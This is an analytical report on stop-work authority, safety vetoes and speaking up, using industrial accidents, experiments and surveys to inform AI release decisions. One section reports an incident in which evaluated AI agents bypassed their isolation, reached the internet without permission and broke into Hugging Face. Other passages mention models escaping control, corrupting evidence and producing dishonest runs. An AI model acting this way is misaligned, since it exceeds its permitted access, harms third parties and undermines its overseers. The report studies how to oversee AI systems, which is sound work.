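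Short pauses cost little, which is a good reason to let junior staff order them. An hour's pause that cost $100,000 and might prevent a $1 billion loss would be worthwhile if the chance of preventing the loss were above 0.01%. For a pause that cost $20 million, the chance would have to be above 2%. It therefore makes sense to accept weak evidence for an hour's pause but require better evidence to extend it to a month.

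An employee working for a rival or a foreign state could use such a power to stop training repeatedly under the guise of safety. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval after about an hour would limit the damage. Alternatively, staff could only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly. That would protect better against sabotage but might be too slow if a model could escape control within minutes, a possibility that experts dispute.

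A more basic objection is that AI has no agreed sign of imminent danger. An escalator passenger can see that someone's clothes are caught, and a chemical plant has pressure limits that engineers set in advance. Perez finds that with AI systems that act on their own, the company largely decides for itself what should trigger a stop, and the system may corrupt the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse expects disputes over what counts as a reasonable belief that AI is dangerous. One engineer might stop a run because the model tried to get around a restriction, while another who sees the same behaviour every week might consider it normal.

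Harm can also build up through steps that each look harmless, but Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations by AI agents, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Such automatic alarms could give staff a specific warning to act on, though a monitor can recognise only the patterns its designers thought to include. For dangers nobody has defined yet, hold points during training may work better than stop-work authority, because nobody would need to prove an emergency.

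Clear triggers do not guarantee that people will act. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to figures Perez cites. Engineers might hesitate even more if they had to interrupt an expensive training run on much vaguer evidence.

### Predictions to test

If a veto works mainly by changing what people propose, safety staff should seldom need to use it, and the projects they review should become safer after they get it. A low number of refusals would therefore not by itself show that the veto was useless. It would be better evidence of that if staff found the same defects at the final review year after year.

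If safety staff stop work too often, records should show many halts that investigators later judged unnecessary, especially when the person who called the halt bore none of the resulting losses. If fear and pressure to finish outweigh any tendency to stop too often, accident investigators should instead find that people saw the danger and had the authority to stop, but kept working.

The argument about appointments implies that safety officers whom a regulator or independent board protects from removal should use their veto more often than officers who have the same formal power but answer only to the chief executive.

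If competition weakens AI safety staff as much as its critics fear, companies are likely to shorten testing and reject requests for delay most often when a rival is about to launch.

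## Accident investigations and records of stopped work

On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010 and at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, people who could have stopped dangerous work saw warning signs and kept going. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar choice about an evaluation of models that later broke into Hugging Face. Investigators have worked out why people didn't stop the work in each accident. Finding out how often workers do stop is much harder, because a stop that prevents an accident seldom leaves much of a record.

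### The Deepwater Horizon blowout

On 20 April 2010 the rig's crew had finished drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and was sealing it so that the rig could leave. Oil and gas entered the well, reached the rig and exploded. The accident killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). BP owned the well and Transocean owned the rig. The federal stop-work rule did not exist yet, so workers' authority to stop a job came from the companies' own safety programmes.

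The crew had a good opportunity to stop before any oil or gas came up. Heavy drilling mud was holding the oil and gas down, and the crew planned to replace it with lighter seawater. The cement at the bottom of the well would then have to keep the oil and gas out. According to the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), the decision to go ahead was made even though the cement had not been shown to hold. The flow that led to the blowout began during this replacement.

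The officers who kept the rig in position had another opportunity to act once gas had reached it. They received 20 alarms for the highest level of gas but did not tell the engine room to begin an emergency shutdown. Running engines can ignite gas, but on a floating rig they also power the thrusters that hold the rig over the well, so shutting them down is a drastic order.

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) contains the government's main findings. According to gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout*, the report listed the missing shutdown order as a contributing cause of the explosion, and the crew's failure to stop work "after encountering multiple hazards and warnings" as a contributing cause of the blowout.

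They blamed the crew's failure on poor communication and an "overall complacency" aboard, PBS reported. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* also lists inadequate emergency training. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Unmanaged Risk in the Gulf* (2011), BP had made decisions that saved money or time without planning for what might go wrong, and had not formally assessed the risks of critical decisions in the days before the blowout. BP and Transocean had a document linking their safety programmes, but it did not cover well control, which keeps oil and gas from escaping.

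The crew also does not seem to have understood how much danger it was in. The regulator's *Safety Alert for the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) describes the flow into the well as "undetected" before it became a blowout. Stop-work authority does little to help when workers have explained away the warning. A hold point might have worked better, because the crew would have had to show an inspector that the cement was sound before removing the mud.

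The finding about the crew calls for some caution because several of the men watching the well that evening died, so investigators could not ask them what they had thought. BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the cementing contractor, blamed one another. Even an accurate finding that workers should have stopped can benefit a company whose own decisions had made the job more dangerous.

### The Chevron Richmond refinery fire

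The Chevron fire shows more clearly why people do not stop work, because everyone survived and investigators interviewed them. Chevron's policy gave "any individual" the responsibility and authority to stop work when an unsafe condition could lead to an undesirable event. The account below comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015).

At about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August 2012, an operator on a routine round found a puddle of oil under a pipe 14 feet above the ground. The pipe carried oil at about 640°F, hot enough to catch fire on contact with air. The operator saw that the section couldn't be closed off, so stopping the flow completely would require shutting down the whole crude oil unit. A supervisor and the shift team leader counted about 40 drips a minute. They considered the leak serious but not bad enough for a shutdown.

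About 40 people came to the scene over the next two and a half hours. Two inspectors told the group that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but that measurements as recent as two months earlier showed it should last until 2016. The group concluded that something local, such as rubbing against a support, had probably caused the leak. They decided to remove the insulation to look for the cause while oil was still flowing through the pipe.

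The warning signs then became much more obvious. When firefighters pulled at the insulation with a long hooked pole, the pipe moved, and the group decided this method was too dangerous. Contractors built a scaffold under the leak so that firefighters could cut the covering away by hand. The firefighters kept working after white vapour came out, but climbed down when oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Operations staff then had the fire crew knock off more insulation with jets of water. Managers decided to shut down the unit only when oil was spraying from the pipe.

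A hot vapour cloud engulfed 19 people and ignited at about 6:30 p.m. Eighteen of them escaped just before it ignited. The other, a firefighter in a fire engine, walked out through the flames in protective clothing, uninjured.

A full shutdown took hours, so the pipe might not have emptied in time even if someone had ordered one at four o'clock. Stopping the insulation work would have taken seconds and kept people away from the pipe. It might also have prevented the rupture, since investigators found that the attempts to expose the leak had made it worse. They matched an apparent puncture in the failed pipe to the tip of a firefighter's pole. The most important decision may therefore have been whether to stop this one small task, which is the kind of decision stop-work authority is meant for.

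### Why nobody at Chevron stopped the job

Several people wanted to stop, and some recommended shutting down the unit, but none formally used their stop-work authority. They left the decision to the managers present. One told investigators, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions." Another had asked whether the group should stop and reconsider, and recalled the managers answering, "This is an emergency. We need it done right now." That employee gave up because everyone else seemed to agree and because of the "flack" that might follow.

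These employees had the power to stop the work but acted as if they could only advise. They gave an opinion, and when a manager disagreed, they thought they had done their part. Having 40 people present probably made this worse, because each could assume that someone better informed would object if the job were dangerous. The inspectors' reassuring figures also gave everyone a reason to doubt their own unease.

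The refinery had some warning from surveys. In 2008, 95% of its operators and mechanics thought they should stop any unsafe work they saw, but only 68% said they would. Between 2008 and 2010, the share who thought stopping work could get them in trouble rose from 7% to 12%, and the share of managers and engineers who said they would stop anyone's unsafe work fell from 77% to 64%. The Chemical Safety Board suggests that these trends could explain why nobody used the authority in 2012. They are probably only part of the explanation, since even in 2010 most operators and mechanics did not expect to get in trouble.

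The refinery had also run a leaking unit before without serious consequences. In April 2010, a hot jet fuel pipe in another unit leaked for two days while operators objected, and managers shut the unit down only after the leak became much worse. After that, nobody needed to forbid a shutdown, because staff had seen that running a unit with a dangerous leak was normal.

Chevron's workers did use their authority for other hazards, such as a skipped step in a procedure, bad weather, missing protective equipment or unsafe work at height. The board found that they had difficulty using it for leaks and other process problems, especially when someone was considering a shutdown. Telling a colleague to put on a harness delays the job by ten minutes and is plainly right, but shutting down a crude oil unit over a leak of 40 drips a minute is far more expensive, and the worker may never be able to prove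 that it was necessary. Delaying an AI launch is much more like shutting down the unit.

The board had reached similar conclusions after a 1999 fire at the Tosco refinery, also in California, killed four people. Tosco's management maintained that workers had the authority to stop the job and should have done so. The board replied that good planning prevents accidents better than stop-work authority. It reasoned that a worker has to use the authority when the pressure to finish is greatest, may have to contradict a supervisor, and leaves expensive contractors idle. Tosco's defence also fits the United Steelworkers' warning about companies using the policy to blame workers.

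After the Richmond fire, the board recommended setting shutdown criteria in advance, so that people responding to a leak would only have to check whether it met them. Chevron wrote such a protocol. The board also wanted to keep stop-work authority, and recommended that California let workers and their representatives stop work they think is unsafe until the employer resolves the matter or the regulator intervenes. This would be close to the Norwegian and Swedish arrangement.

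### The specialists who had warned about the pipe

The pipe might not have leaked if Chevron had followed its own specialists' advice. They had recommended that refineries inspect every section of pipe at risk from this type of corrosion, or replace the pipe with a more resistant steel. Steel with little silicon can corrode 2 to 10 times faster than the steel next to it, so ordinary inspections, which measure only some parts of a pipe, could miss a section that was nearly worn through.

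Inspectors and engineers at Chevron's Richmond refinery tried for years to have the whole pipe inspected or replaced with better steel, but Chevron did neither. They could only recommend the work for the refinery's big maintenance shutdowns, including those of 2007 and 2011, and a planning team chose what to include. If the team rejected a proposal, the person who made it had to come forward and argue for it again. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the system relied on the "persuasive abilities" of people who did not control the final decision or the money.

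This case is unusually direct evidence about advisory roles. The company's own experts gave correct advice years before the accident, but other work took priority in planning, apparently without anyone deciding that the refinery should accept the risk of a fire. The same could happen to an AI safety team whose findings compete with features for a place on the launch schedule.

The board proposed that one person or group at each refinery have the authority to carry out important safety programmes and be accountable for them. It did not propose giving inspectors a veto, but it wanted anyone whose recommendation was denied or deferred to be able to take it to more senior managers.

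### Why accident reports are a biased sample

Both accidents fit the prediction that fear and pressure to finish would outweigh any tendency to stop too often. But investigators write major reports about accidents, and a successful stop usually means there was no accident, so reading only these reports would make almost any stop-work policy look useless.

Suppose workers at a group of refineries face 1,000 dangerous jobs, and 5% of dangerous jobs end in a serious accident if nobody stops them. If workers stop 900, the other 100 lead to about five accidents, and if they stop only 100, the other 900 lead to about 45. Workers use the authority nine times as often in the first case and prevent 40 more accidents, but in either case an investigator who read a single accident report would find a worker who could have stopped the job but didn't.

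Hindsight also biases accident reports. An investigator knows which small leak came before a fire, but the workers had presumably seen many leaks that came to nothing, which the report does not describe. Accident reports also leave out needless stops, so they cannot show whether a policy that prevents accidents wastes more than it saves.

Accident investigations are most useful for explaining how stop-work authority fails. A single thorough investigation can establish that a worker with full authority to stop the job deferred to a manager, which a count of stops would not show. Estimating how often this happens requires records from ordinary working days.

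### Counts of halts in Sweden

Sweden has one of the few official series. The 2025 annual report of Arbetsmiljöverket, the Swedish Work Environment Authority, counts the safety representatives' halts that employers asked it to review:

| Year | Halts referred by employers | Inspections that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

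Covid accounted for 30 of the cases in 2021, so the total for 2025 is high by recent standards. It is still only roughly one disputed halt a year for every 860 safety representatives. Sweden had about 96,000 representatives in 2023, according to unions' figures in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report to the government on recruiting more of them.

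The true number of halts must be higher, because an employer who accepts a halt and fixes the problem has no reason to call the authority. These figures don't show whether it is twice as high or fifty times as high.

Representatives more often use a slower procedure that lets work continue. They can ask the employer to deal with a hazard and, if the response is unsatisfactory, ask the authority to step in. They did this 469 times in 2025, about four times for every disputed halt. This suggests that they do not halt work over every disagreement, although the two procedures also cover different dangers, since a halt normally requires one that is immediate and serious.

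In 2025, 36 of the cases came from health and social care, 19 from education and 12 from transport. The most common reasons across all industries were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment, rather than heavy machinery. For example, a representative in a care home may halt work because a resident has attacked staff. Representatives therefore use the power well beyond the factories and building sites where its value is most obvious, including when they must judge how a person will behave.

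The series counts disputes but not how many halts the authority upheld. In many cases the authority gets the two sides to work out a solution themselves, so it never makes a decision. In others it decides from documents and telephone calls, without a visit. Even if the share of halts upheld were published, it would be hard to interpret, because the clearest cases probably settle first. But the frequent settlements suggest that outside review need not be slow or hostile, and that the inspector's power to decide is useful even when it isn't used.

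A low count could mean that Swedish workplaces are safe, that employers usually fix hazards when asked, or that representatives are afraid. There is some evidence of fear. In focus groups for the government report, participants from blue-collar unions said people avoid becoming representatives partly because they fear falling out with managers and colleagues. They also thought that being known as troublesome could threaten someone whose employment was insecure. The participants were experienced union officials and representatives describing other people's reluctance, so their comments do not show how many halts fear prevents.

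Employers reported about 24,500 deaths, serious injuries and serious near misses to the authority in 2025, more than 200 for each of the 112 disputed halts. Many of these events happened without warning, and some halts never became disputes. Even so, if representatives halted work at every serious danger, there would probably be more than 112 disputes a year.

### Making a stop cheap

In Toyota's car plants, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord beside the assembly line, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they have not fixed the fault by the time the car reaches the end of that work station. Pulling the cord is an ordinary part of the job, so workers who do it are not seen as troublemakers.

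The arrangement removes much of what made the Chevron employees hesitate. The worker does not have to be sure, win an argument or take responsibility for a long stoppage. The signal quickly brings a second person, and the disruption grows only if the problem turns out to be real. This suits small, frequent faults on a line that can restart in moments. A refinery unit cannot restart that quickly, and model launches are too rare for stopping them to become routine. Automated tests and training runs are better suited to the arrangement because a company runs them constantly and can often resume them from a saved copy.

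### Two laboratory stand-downs

Managers can stop far more than a worker can, and two American laboratories show how blunt that power may be.

In July 2004 Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, appeared to have lost two computer disks holding classified information. That month a laser also injured a student intern's eye. The director, Peter Nanos, halted nearly all work at the laboratory, which employed about 12,000 people. Staff had to review their procedures before resuming work, and some of the riskier work did not restart for months.

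Estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million, by the laboratory, to about $370 million, by the government agency that oversees it. They differ mainly in how much of the idle staff's time they include. Investigators eventually concluded that the missing disks had never existed, although someone had entered bar codes for them in an inventory.

Many scientists were angry that Nanos had blamed a "cowboy" culture for the laboratory's problems, and they resented losing months of work over a failure that most of them had no part in. Some staff publicly disputed that the laboratory's safety record was worse than that of similar institutions. Nanos left in 2005.

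The stand-down responded to two real problems, a laser injury and poor record-keeping, but neither required stopping thousands of unrelated projects. Halting only laser work and classified work that used removable disks would have covered both at a fraction of the cost. Los Alamos is the best example here of a halt that cost too much, and a director ordered it, not a cautious worker or safety officer.

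A smaller halt came in April 2025, when NIH ordered its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland, to stop research, including work on some of the deadliest known viruses. The health department attributed the halt to problems among contract staff that had damaged the facility's safety culture. Press reports described an allegation that one worker had deliberately made a hole in a colleague's protective equipment. NIH also put the facility's director on leave.

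If that allegation was true, a wide halt is easier to defend here than it was at Los Alamos. Staff in a high-containment laboratory depend on one another's honesty, and stopping one experiment does little good if someone may be sabotaging protective equipment. But outsiders had to take the government's explanation largely on trust. The halt also came while the administration was changing NIH's research priorities, so people who distrusted the administration could suspect another motive.

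In both cases, the order came from senior leadership and applied to everyone, including people whose work nobody had criticised. A biosafety officer might have been able to stop only the dangerous work, but NIH's rules generally don't give biosafety officers that power. If nobody in an organisation has the authority to stop a specific piece of work, its only effective response to a serious problem may be a very broad shutdown.

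### The stopping decision at OpenAI

On 27 June 2026 a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to AI agents communicating through an improvised message board during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant to keep many of these agents isolated from one another. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

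The decision is less visible in OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day. Its timeline has 16 entries between 12 May and 19 July, but none for 27 June. The two accounts do not conflict, but a reader of the timeline alone would not learn that staff had considered stopping the evaluation more than three weeks before they stopped it.

OpenAI had another opportunity in early July. The agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, and on 5 July the company opened a security incident. Staff blocked a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed, on 7 July according to Not For Private Gain. Within days, the agents began breaking into Hugging Face. On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation runs, and the next day it connected the agents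 to the break-in.

In late May, an internal team noticed the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. The information had stayed with the team that found it, much as the concerns about Chevron's pipe stayed with its inspectors.

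The warning signs were also unusually ambiguous. The evaluation tested whether models could break into computer systems, so responders should have expected some suspicious activity. OpenAI was not running its monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests, so responders had to judge the danger without some of the best evidence of what the agents were trying to do. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

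OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The hindsight bias in accident reports applies here too, since nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts were harmless. But even without knowing what happened later, there was a case for a pause on 27 June, because agents were communicating when they should have been isolated, nobody yet understood why, and pausing an internal test would not have delayed any customer.

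A pause alone might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation in June, fixed the fault it knew about and restarted, which is roughly what it did in July. Under the United Steelworkers' condition, work stays stopped until someone has investigated the hazard and dealt with it. To meet that condition, OpenAI would have had to find out why isolated agents were able to communicate, and might have discovered what the internal team had seen in May.

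Under OpenAI's August procedure for highest-priority alerts, teams pause when in doubt. This might have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, but the monitoring system may not have given that alert the highest priority. The procedure also would not have settled who could restart the work, and that was the decision that went wrong in July.

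## Surveys, interviews and experiments on stopping and being heard

People who see a danger often keep quiet about it, even when they would lose almost nothing by speaking up. Those who do speak up prevent harm only if someone acts on the warning. Accident reports can show both problems in single cases but not how common they are. Experiments and field studies give some idea of how common they are, though most concern dangers that are already present rather than ones that may appear months after a launch.

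### The plank experiments

Researchers studying whether people speak up need a danger that looks real but can't hurt anyone. In *Walking the Plank* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019), participants thought they had joined a study of creativity. They listed uses for a plank and some wooden blocks, then helped a research assistant try out ideas that supposedly came from an earlier participant. One idea was to lay the plank across two chairs and sit on it. The instructions gave its maximum load as 45 kg, and a broken plank lay nearby, but the plank they were testing could hold at least 125 kg.

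The first experiment had 129 participants, 62 of whom received the warning about the load. Fifty of the 62 thought the plank could not hold their own weight, but 29 of those 50 said nothing before someone sat down. Whether the assistant or the participant was about to sit made no clear difference, although some participants quietly protected themselves by keeping their weight on their feet.

In the second experiment, with 69 people, the researchers also asked participants directly whether they had been concerned. Of the 28 who said they had been, 16 had kept quiet. In the third, with 75 people, the assistant walked across a plank with a stated limit of 30 kg, and 25 of the 51 concerned participants kept quiet. The same team reviewed earlier research, which had found that people raise about 44% of their concerns on average.

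These participants had no job to lose and no expensive work to delay. Even so, in the third experiment the people who hid their concern were more afraid than those who spoke up of looking like troublemakers, offending the assistant or making a mistake. A ban on reprisals would therefore remove only some of the reasons for silence on a rig or at an AI company.

Most participants were students, and some may have assumed a university would not let anyone get hurt. That would make their silence more reasonable than a rig worker's. But employees can make the same assumption about their employer, as the refinery workers did when they left the decision to managers who seemed better informed. A junior tester may likewise assume someone senior has already considered a worrying result.

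### What people report about themselves

The second experiment also gives a reason to distrust surveys. Shortly after the plank test, the researchers asked participants whether they had raised a concern, and about 23% of the answers did not match what the participants had done. Participants were much more likely to say they had given a warning when they hadn't than to forget one they had given.

If people misreport what they did a few minutes ago, they will probably be even worse at predicting what they would do in an emergency. The surveys at Chevron's refinery may therefore have overstated how many workers would stop an unsafe job. The decline in the share of the refinery's managers and engineers who said they would stop one is more informative, because people's tendency to flatter themselves probably did not change much in two years.

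Surveys are also the usual evidence that workers fear punishment. Safety+Health, for example, mentions one in which many employees feared retaliation for using stop-work authority. Such answers help explain why workers stay silent, but they don't show how many dangerous jobs went ahead as a result. An AI company would have the same problem if it asked its testers whether they would object to a dangerous launch. It would learn more by counting the objections they had made and finding out what happened to each.

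### Speaking up too late

Noort, Reader and Gillespie repeated the plank test with 404 people in *The sounds of safety silence* (2021) to find out when people speak up and what encourages them to. The assistant again proposed a footbridge, had the participant set it up, announced a plan to walk over it and then did so. Of the 392 participants the researchers could analyse, 309 were concerned, and almost exactly half of those 309 spoke up.

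Of the 187 people who gave a warning, including some who weren't especially concerned, 104 waited until the assistant was about to cross the footbridge or was already crossing. Only 44 spoke when the assistant first suggested the footbridge, and another 39 while they were putting it together. Seven people raised a concern and then backed down.

Some warnings were also easy to miss. One participant said, "Be careful. Ah wait. Hmm. And then… Okay." Participants who never gave a clear warning still tended to use some language about danger, such as questions about the footbridge or half-finished objections. An attentive listener might have noticed that something was wrong and asked.

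Before the test, the assistant told some participants that they were free to share their opinions and that this would not affect their £5 payment. The assistant told the others to keep their opinions to themselves, and added that sharing them might reduce the payment. The odds of staying silent at the first stage were about a fifth as high in the encouraged group. The experiment had no neutral group, so part of this difference may be due to the threat silencing people rather than the encouragement helping them.

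The danger becomes more obvious as a person walks towards a weak plank, and this seems to push people into speaking up. A launch date gives no similar push, because the model looks no more dangerous the day before launch than it did a month earlier. Testers who wait for the danger to feel immediate may wait until customers are already using the model. The first stage of the footbridge experiment is therefore the closest match to a release decision, and only about 11% of participants spoke up then. Some of the others may not have noticed the danger yet, because it was less obvious at that stage.

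### Being heard

Noort, Reader and Gillespie also studied real accidents to find out whether people listen to warnings, since the assistant in their plank experiments always responded in a set way. For *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021), they collected transcripts of flight crews' conversations from 172 air accidents between 1962 and 2018, in which 11,001 people died. Research assistants read 14,128 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers, and marked each one that pointed out a danger. They then checked the next three remarks to see whether the others acted on the warning, agreed with it, ignored it or rejected it.

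Someone in the crew mentioned a danger in all but two of the accidents. That count includes remarks by captains and remarks that were not forceful, so it isn't evidence that junior pilots readily challenge their captains. On one military flight, the co-pilot said "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, but the crew did not react quickly enough and 24 people died.

Crews responded well to every warning in 82 accidents and repeatedly responded badly in 33. Junior members received worse responses than captains did. On TWA flight 514, which hit the ground after descending too early, the first officer complained several times that the altimeter was "jumping around". The captain was trying to see the ground and did not reply. The first officer's remarks sounded more like grumbling than a warning, so the crew had trouble with both speaking up and listening.

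Crews also raised fewer dangers when colleagues responded badly, but this relationship explained only about 4% of the variation between accidents. Fear of offending a superior seems to have had some effect as well, since first officers and flight engineers spoke up less at airlines from countries where people more readily accept inequalities of power.

The sample has the same bias as other accident reports, so the study can't show how often listening works. Airlines keep recordings of normal flights and close calls confidential, so Noort and colleagues had nothing to compare the accidents with.

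This also complicates the finding about training. In the early 1980s airlines began to teach crews to cooperate, including by raising and accepting concerns. In accidents after 1981, crews responded better to warnings but gave fewer of them. Crew members may no longer have had to repeat their warnings, or the training may have prevented many of the accidents that a warning could prevent, so that crews had less to warn about in the accidents that still happened.

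*Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) partly avoids the problem by comparing 412 incidents that differed in severity. When team members had lost track of what was happening, good listening helped them recover, and the incidents in which they recovered were less severe. *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) similarly concludes from aviation crews' responses that discussing a concern helps a crew form a shared and accurate picture of the danger. Severity could still partly explain poor listening, because a crew in a severe emergency has less time to listen.

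The difference between speaking and being heard applies directly to AI companies, but the frequencies probably don't, because a captain who ignores a warning is likely to die with everyone else and most executives have less reason to listen. The researchers scored agreement and action separately, which is worth copying because an executive can agree with a tester, thank them for a useful report, and still launch on schedule.

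### Where stopping is routine

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found that stopping work was routine at a water utility, whereas most research on stop-work authority treats it as a difficult act of courage. The lead researcher spent three months at the utility, mainly with ten workers in six repair crews. Workers who repaired small leaks alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew. On more than half the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job.

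The workers mostly did not think of these as safety decisions. They handed a job over because another crew had better equipment or more people, because it would outlast their shift, or because it would cut off many homes' water around dinner time. They did not have to justify the decision to the scheduling office, and new workers talked with each other about which jobs to hand over. Havinga and colleagues counted every job that a crew considered leaving unfinished or did not finish as planned, so these figures do not show how often crews stopped because of danger. But some handovers made the work safer, for example by keeping tired workers off long jobs.

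Written rules had much less influence. Crews completed a safety checklist before hazardous work, and all but one crew thought some items were impossible to satisfy. They carried on anyway, because the next crew would face the same items with the same tools. The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop only one job, which was inside a railway corridor and needed a rail observer. That requirement worked because the company could send an observer and then do the job more safely.

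Crews were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water, when they would have to leave an open hole in the street, or when no other crew was free. They would then consult the scheduling office and often continue.

Focus groups run by Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) also suggest that whether work stops depends on procedures, colleagues and technical conditions as well as a worker's willingness to stop it. Participants mentioned job security, disagreements about the risk and fear of other people's reactions. They found a formal stop-work policy useful because it gave them a reason to cite for stopping.

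The two studies differ slightly on the value of a stop-work policy. Havinga and colleagues doubt that workers need one where stopping is already normal, and note that assertiveness training has worked in exercises without clearly improving safety. But their sample was only ten workers at one utility, and stopping is unusually easy for a crew that can pass a leak to someone else. The refinery workers who needed to shut down a whole unit could not hand off the problem, and neither could a team that wanted to delay a flagship AI launch.

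An AI company could make it easier to halt a launch by preparing an alternative in advance, such as a release to a few partners or a second launch date. The safety team could then recommend the alternative instead of arguing for cancellation. This would help only if the alternative were safer, since a two-week delay does not by itself fix a problem that affects every user.

### After a near miss

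A company that takes a risk and gets away with it may learn the wrong lesson. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which luck helped prevent a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and quite differently after a failure.

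In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager may therefore accept the safety staff's figures and still not feel that the danger is serious.

People can reasonably become more confident after a run of good outcomes, but usually only slightly. Suppose an executive thinks it equally likely that each launch carries a 1% or a 5% chance of disaster. Ten launches without a disaster would happen about 90% of the time if the risk were 1%, and about 60% of the time if it were 5%. After ten such launches, the executive should raise the probability that the risk is 1% from 50% to only about 60%, although ten successes feel like much stronger evidence.

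The effect extends beyond managers. Newswise describes research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which people who had escaped an earlier disaster by luck took fewer precautions against hurricanes. But near misses can also make people more careful, as Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) recognise in the title of *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. How people respond may depend largely on whether they remember the event as proof that their defences held or as a disaster that almost happened.

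Leaders may be able to influence whether an organisation recognises near misses. According to Design World, researchers who studied problems on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 found that the agency recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. The researchers studied records rather than running an experiment, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as public attention after an accident.

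The near-miss experiments are more relevant to release decisions than most of the other findings, because they concern managers who have time to weigh an uncertain failure. If a company launched a model that had produced six dishonest runs in 200 and heard no complaints, executives might accept ten in 200 the next time. They might not know whether the first launch had gone well, since users may not notice an invented safety check. Setting the limit before the tests would make it harder for executives to accept more dishonest runs after each launch. It would also make this harder for safety staff, whom a quiet launch may reassure just as much.

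### Rank and independence at banks

If people listen less to juniors, giving the safety officer a higher rank might help. The best-known evidence comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and scored each on the strength and independence of its risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives, and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee was experienced and active.

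Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares performed better. They also had lower "tail risk", roughly how much shareholders lost on the worst trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

These results are consistent with powerful risk officers restraining their colleagues. But banks chose how much power to give their risk officers, and a cautious bank may both appoint a senior risk officer and avoid risky loans, so the officer could have little effect. Similarly, households with smoke alarms might have fewer fires because the people who buy alarms are also more careful with candles.

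Using the previous year's score helps to establish which came first, and comparing a bank with itself over time would remove the effect of fixed differences between banks. Neither method accounts for changes in a bank's attitude to risk. If a new board became worried about mortgages in 2005, it might promote the risk officer that year and sell the mortgages the next, and the promotion would look like the cause of the sale. The bias could also make strong risk officers look less effective than they are, because a bank that planned to take more risk might hire a stronger officer to manage it. A clearer test would need a regulator to impose stronger risk officers on some banks and not on others, ideally at random.

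The study also measures status more than formal authority. A well-paid risk officer might influence the chief executive without being able to veto anything, so the results support giving safety staff a high rank at least as much as they support giving them a veto. The results are still more relevant to AI releases than studies of rigs or cockpits, because a bad loan, like a bad model, can look fine for months. But banks have much better evidence to work with, since they have decades of data on how often borrowers default and an AI company has nothing similar for a new model.

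### Technology workers

Interviews with technology workers in the early 2020s found many of the same obstacles as the industrial studies. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethical standards into their companies' products. These workers had trouble getting attention because their companies were organised around product launches. The companies also rewarded measurable progress, which ethics work seldom produced. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on to persuade product teams. As a result, raising a concern became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

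Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, drew on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews with software engineers across five continents. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to military uses and surveillance, and some questioned whether their industry should exist. Many could identify a problem but could not get it fixed. Insecure jobs and worries about visas or money made it harder to press a concern, and even engineers in a relatively strong position often lacked the power to change a product. Widder and colleagues concluded that training engineers to notice ethical problems was not enough, and that engineers needed more collective power to resolve them.

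Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They were published before the first frontier safety frameworks, and few of their participants did work like testing a model for hacking ability. Today's safety teams have more formal procedures and can produce figures that executives find harder to dismiss than a general ethical objection. The participants also chose to take part, and people with frustrating experiences may have been more willing to, so the interviews are good evidence of how companies can neglect a concern but not of how often they do.

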